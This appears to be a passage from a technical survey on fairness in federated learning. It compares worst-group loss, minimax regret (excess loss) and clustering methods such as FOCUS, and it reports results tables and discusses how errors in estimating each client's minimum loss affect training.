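Real groups can differ in difficulty too. Mohri and colleagues trained a language model on documents and conversations. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per word, so lower is better. They also trained a separate model on each type of text, and its loss can serve as a rough minimum for that type. The excess in the table is the logarithm of the ratio of a model's perplexity to that of the model trained only on that type of text.

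| Training | Documents: perplexity | Documents: excess | Conversations: perplexity | Conversations: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That type of text only | 83.97 | 0 | 61.01 | 0 |
| All text, ordinary average | 96.98 | 0.14 | 62.50 | 0.02 |
| Worst-group training | 86.33 | 0.03 | 78.48 | 0.25 |

Worst-group training lowered the worst perplexity, as intended, but raised the largest excess from 0.14 to 0.25. Documents were harder to predict even for a model trained only on them, so training kept favouring them after most of their excess was gone.

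In another test by Mohri and colleagues, worst-group training helped by both measures. The task was to use census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the data covered 413 people with doctorates and 32,148 without. Ordinary training was right for 69.6% of people with doctorates and 82.2% of the others, while worst-group training was right for 71.5% and 80.2%. Models trained on each group alone reached 73.6% and 82.3%, so worst-group training cut the largest shortfall from 4.0 points to 2.1, leaving both groups 2.1 points below their own models. Under ordinary training, people with doctorates had both the higher loss and the larger excess, so both objectives favoured them.

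Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, adapted worst-client training to large numbers of phones. A single phone has only a few hundred examples, too few for a useful guarantee, so the method groups the data into a few domains. Each round, the clients report their loss on each domain. The server sums the reports without seeing individual ones, then multiplies each domain's weight by a factor that grows with its loss.

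They trained a model to predict the next word in questions and answers on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, with text from 342,000 users. Compared with FedAvg, perplexity fell from 53.1 to 51.9 on answers but rose from 43.4 to 52.7 on questions. In log loss, the increase on questions was more than eight times the decrease on answers. A model trained only on answers had a perplexity of 52.9, so FedAvg's 53.1 was already close to what that network could achieve on answers. In a test on real phone keyboards, perplexity fell from 56.0 to 53.4 for Argentine Spanish but rose from 44.2 to 52.2 for US Spanish.

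These groups differ in the kind of text they contain, and nobody measured how noisy they are. In Carey and Wu's digit experiment, noise did differ between clients. Worst-client training there raised the noisiest client's accuracy from 87.3% to 91.2% and lowered the cleanest client's from 96.0% to 91.3%.

### Subtracting each client's minimum loss

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes minimising the worst regret across distributions instead of the worst loss. A model's regret on a distribution is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss of any model in the same family. If the family contains the Bayes classifier, the regret is the excess error.

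The example uses two models that estimate a mean. One always answers 0.3 and the other always answers 0.6. The outcome is always 0.1 on one distribution, and 0 or 1 with equal probability on the other.

| Model | Loss on the fixed outcome | Loss on the coin toss | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Answers 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

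Minimising the largest loss selects 0.6, while minimising the largest regret selects 0.3, which is much closer to the mean of the fixed outcome and only slightly worse for the coin toss.

The training algorithm works like a game, with each client as one distribution:

1. Train a separate model on each client's data and record its loss, which estimates the client's minimum.
2. Give all clients equal weight.
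3. Train a shared model on the weighted average of the clients' losses.
4. Subtract each client's recorded minimum from its loss under the shared model, and multiply its weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and combine the resulting shared models.

In the example with clients A and B, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give w = 0.1, with an excess of 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B. B's weight would then rise until w reached 0.5.

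Agarwal and Zhang prove that, for squared loss and a convex family of models, the worst regret approaches the best achievable level at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The worst loss can approach its own best level no faster than 1/√n, because noise makes a loss harder to measure than a difference between two losses. But their method needs a lot of compute. They suggest n² repetitions, each with a full training run, so 1,000 examples would require a million runs.

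*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives two methods that reduce this computation. The first trains one model per client, measures each model's loss on fresh examples, and then trains the shared model once, adjusting the client weights as it learns. For m clients and T examples per client in each stage, the optimisation error shrinks roughly as √(log m / T). The second trains all the models at the same time and can stop at any point. It computes the loss of the shared model and of the client's own model on the same example, so much of the noise in that label cancels.

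Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, also compute each group's minimum first. In every later step, they find the group weights by solving a small optimisation problem based on the current excess losses and gradients. For linear regression, they show that subtracting the minimum removes a group's residual variance from its loss, leaving only the squared distance between the shared coefficients and the group's own best coefficients, measured on that group's inputs. They apply the method to data from hundreds of kidney transplant centres, where the groups are real sites.

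Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, avoid training a separate model for each group's minimum. With squared loss, a model h is good if h(x) is close to the true mean of the label at x. They let an opponent propose a correction f(x) to the model, and give it the score

E[2(Y − h(X)) f(X) − f(X)²]

The best correction f is the gap between the true mean and the prediction, and its score is the average squared gap. The noise in Y averages out because f depends only on the input. For client A above, the best correction to the prediction w is −w, which scores w², and the variance of 4 does not affect the score. The shared model minimises the highest score the opponent can get on any group. In tests on synthetic data and celebrity photographs, the method ran faster than minimax regret and performed about as well.

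### Equal excess as fairness between clients

*FOCUS* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) measures fairness in federated learning by the largest difference in excess loss between any two clients, where a smaller difference is fairer. A client with noisy data may therefore have a high loss without the model counting as unfair to it.

Their training method, also called FOCUS, does not subtract any minimum losses. It sorts clients into M groups and trains a model for each:

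1. The server sends all M models to every client.
2. Each client computes the loss of each model on its own data. It then updates its probability of belonging to each group, multiplying the old probability by exp(−loss) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.
3. Each client trains all M models on its data, and the server averages each model over the clients, weighted by their probabilities of belonging to that group.
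4. After many rounds, a client predicts with the average of the M models' predictions, weighted by its probabilities.

A high local Bayes error does not distort the grouping. The client's minimum loss is part of its loss under every model, so it multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor, which cancels when they are rescaled.

The researchers compared methods in three tests, each with ten clients. In the digit test, seven clients had ordinary images, two had images rotated by 90 degrees, and one had upside-down images. In the test with CIFAR photographs, three clients had upside-down images. In the third test, seven clients had restaurant reviews and three had film reviews. The table gives the average accuracy and the gap, which is the largest difference in excess log loss between two clients.

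| Method | Digits: accuracy | Gap | Photographs: accuracy | Gap | Reviews: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 92.9% | 0.363 | 65.4% | 1.115 | 94.0% | 0.098 |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 86.1% | 0.612 | 59.2% | 0.473 | 93.8% | 0.051 |
| q-FFL, q = 10 | 68.5% | 0.253 | 12.1% | 0.379 | 90.9% | 0.070 |
| Worst-client training | 88.5% | 0.220 | 66.1% | 0.595 | 93.4% | 0.049 |
| FOCUS | 95.3% | 0.094 | 68.8% | 0.360 | 94.0% | 0.047 |

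FOCUS has the smallest gap in the table on all three datasets and is at least as accurate as the others. Most of its advantage comes from training separate models. When Chu and colleagues assigned each client to one group and ran FedAvg within the groups, they got 95.4% accuracy and a gap of 0.099 on the digits, almost the same as FOCUS.

The clients in these experiments had different images or texts, but their labels were equally clean. An upside-down 6 looks like an ordinary 9, so clients give the same image different labels, and no single model can fit them all. The experiments show how much accuracy separate models recover when clients' labels conflict, but they don't test whether scoring by excess error protects clean clients from noisy ones.

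A small gap can also come from a model that is equally bad for every client. On the photographs, q-FFL with q = 10 had an accuracy of 12.1%, barely better than guessing among ten classes, yet its gap was close to that of FOCUS. With q = 5, its accuracy was 18.1% and its gap was 0.313, smaller than FOCUS's. Minimising the largest excess avoids this problem, because such a model has a high excess for every client.

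### When the estimated minimum is wrong

Minimum losses are unknown in practice, and errors in estimating them change the shared model. Suppose client B has so little data that the model it trains alone has a loss of 0.3, although its minimum loss is 0. The server subtracts 0.3 from B's loss, so the two clients appear equally well served at w = 0.35, where B's true excess is 0.42 and A's is 0.12. The server has treated loss caused by B's lack of data as noise and given B less influence. This error is most likely for small clients, which also have the most to gain from joint training.

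The harm is limited, however, because if no estimate is off by more than δ, the resulting model's worst excess is at most 2δ above the lowest possible worst excess. The server can also improve the estimates by comparing several models. The lowest loss that any of them reaches on a client's held-out data is a better estimate of that client's minimum than the loss of the client's own model, provided there are enough held-out data to rule out luck. For example, Ro and colleagues' worst-domain training reached a perplexity of 51.9 on answers, lower than the 52.9 of the model trained on answers alone.

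Memorisation causes the opposite error. The formulas of Agarwal and Zhang and of Mo and colleagues subtract the lowest *training* loss, which is close to zero for any network that can memorise its labels, however noisy they are. The subtraction then changes almost nothing, so both methods effectively become worst-client training. The method of Hastings and colleagues has the same weakness. If the correction f can take any value at each training example, the opponent's best choice is the model's error on that example, and the score equals the raw squared loss. The three-stage method of Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem by measuring each minimum on fresh examples.

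A weak family of models can also make a client look noisy. Suppose client A's labels follow a curve with no noise, but the models can only fit straight lines. A's lowest loss within the family might be 4, and minimax regret would subtract it as if it were noise. Mo and colleagues call this lowest loss the Bayes risk, and Chu and colleagues estimate the Bayes error by training the same kind of network on clients with similar data. Both can be well above the true Bayes error.

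This is a mistake if the federation concludes that A's data are bad, but not if it is only choosing between shared models of the same family, because none of them could serve client A any better. If a larger model trained on A's data has clearly lower loss on held-out examples, the old minimum was partly approximation error.

Label noise causes a further problem even if the server knows every minimum exactly. If 40% of client A's labels are flipped at random, A's excess error on the recorded labels is one fifth of its excess error on the true ones. If both clients have an excess of 2 points on the recorded labels, the excess on the true labels is 2 points for the clean client B but 10 points for A. Scoring by excess on the recorded labels therefore favours the clean client too much. If the flip rate ρ is known, the server can correct this by dividing A's excess by 1 − 2ρ. One version of Agarwal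 and Zhang's method already divides each distribution's regret by its own constant, although they use it to allow for differences in statistical precision.

### Which measure is fair?

Li and colleagues consider a model fairer if its accuracy is more uniform across devices, while keeping a similar average. They do not ask for identical accuracy, which would be a bad goal when clients have different Bayes errors. If the lowest possible error is 20% for one client and 2% for another, their errors can be equal only if the second client's error is at least 20%.

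Chu and colleagues add that holders of good data may leave a federation that treats them this way. In Carey and Wu's digit test, the cleanest client was about five points less accurate after worst-client training than when it trained alone.

There is also a case for counting all of a noisy client's errors. Patients at a hospital with old scanners are affected by every error the model makes, including those that are unavoidable given the scans. The scans may be poor because the hospital was short of money, but a measure that subtracts the hospital's Bayes error treats their quality as fixed. Mohri and colleagues define fairness as the lowest possible loss for the worst-off group, which counts all errors. But they concede that their method only reduces bias from the training procedure and cannot correct bias in the data.

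No choice of client weights can remove a Bayes error. In the example with two clients, worst-client training lowers A's loss by only 0.25 compared with w = 0.5, and raises B's by 0.75. Halving the variance of A's measurements would lower A's loss by 2 without raising B's. The raw loss is therefore a good guide to which client needs better scanners or more careful labels, while the excess loss is a better guide to how the server should weight the clients it has.

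Minimising the largest excess can still give odd results. In another example by Agarwal and Zhang, the lowest possible losses on two groups are 0 and 0.4. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, so its excess is 0.5 on both groups. Another has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4, so its excess is just over 0.5 on the first group and 0 on the second. Minimising the largest excess selects the first model, although the second is much better for one group and almost as good for the other. Agarwal and Zhang think that worst-loss training, which selects the second model, makes the better choice here. The problem comes from considering only the maximum. Adding up the squared excesses would favour the second model, with a total of about 0.25 against 0.5.

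For a client deciding whether to join, the relevant question is whether the shared model beats the one it could train alone. *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026) compares bounds on a client's excess loss in the two cases. These bounds involve the same trade-off between more data and mismatched clients as those of Mansour and colleagues. In the digit test, the noisiest client got a more accurate model by training alone than from FedAvg. Both models were tested on that client's data, so the comparison does not require an estimate of its Bayes error.
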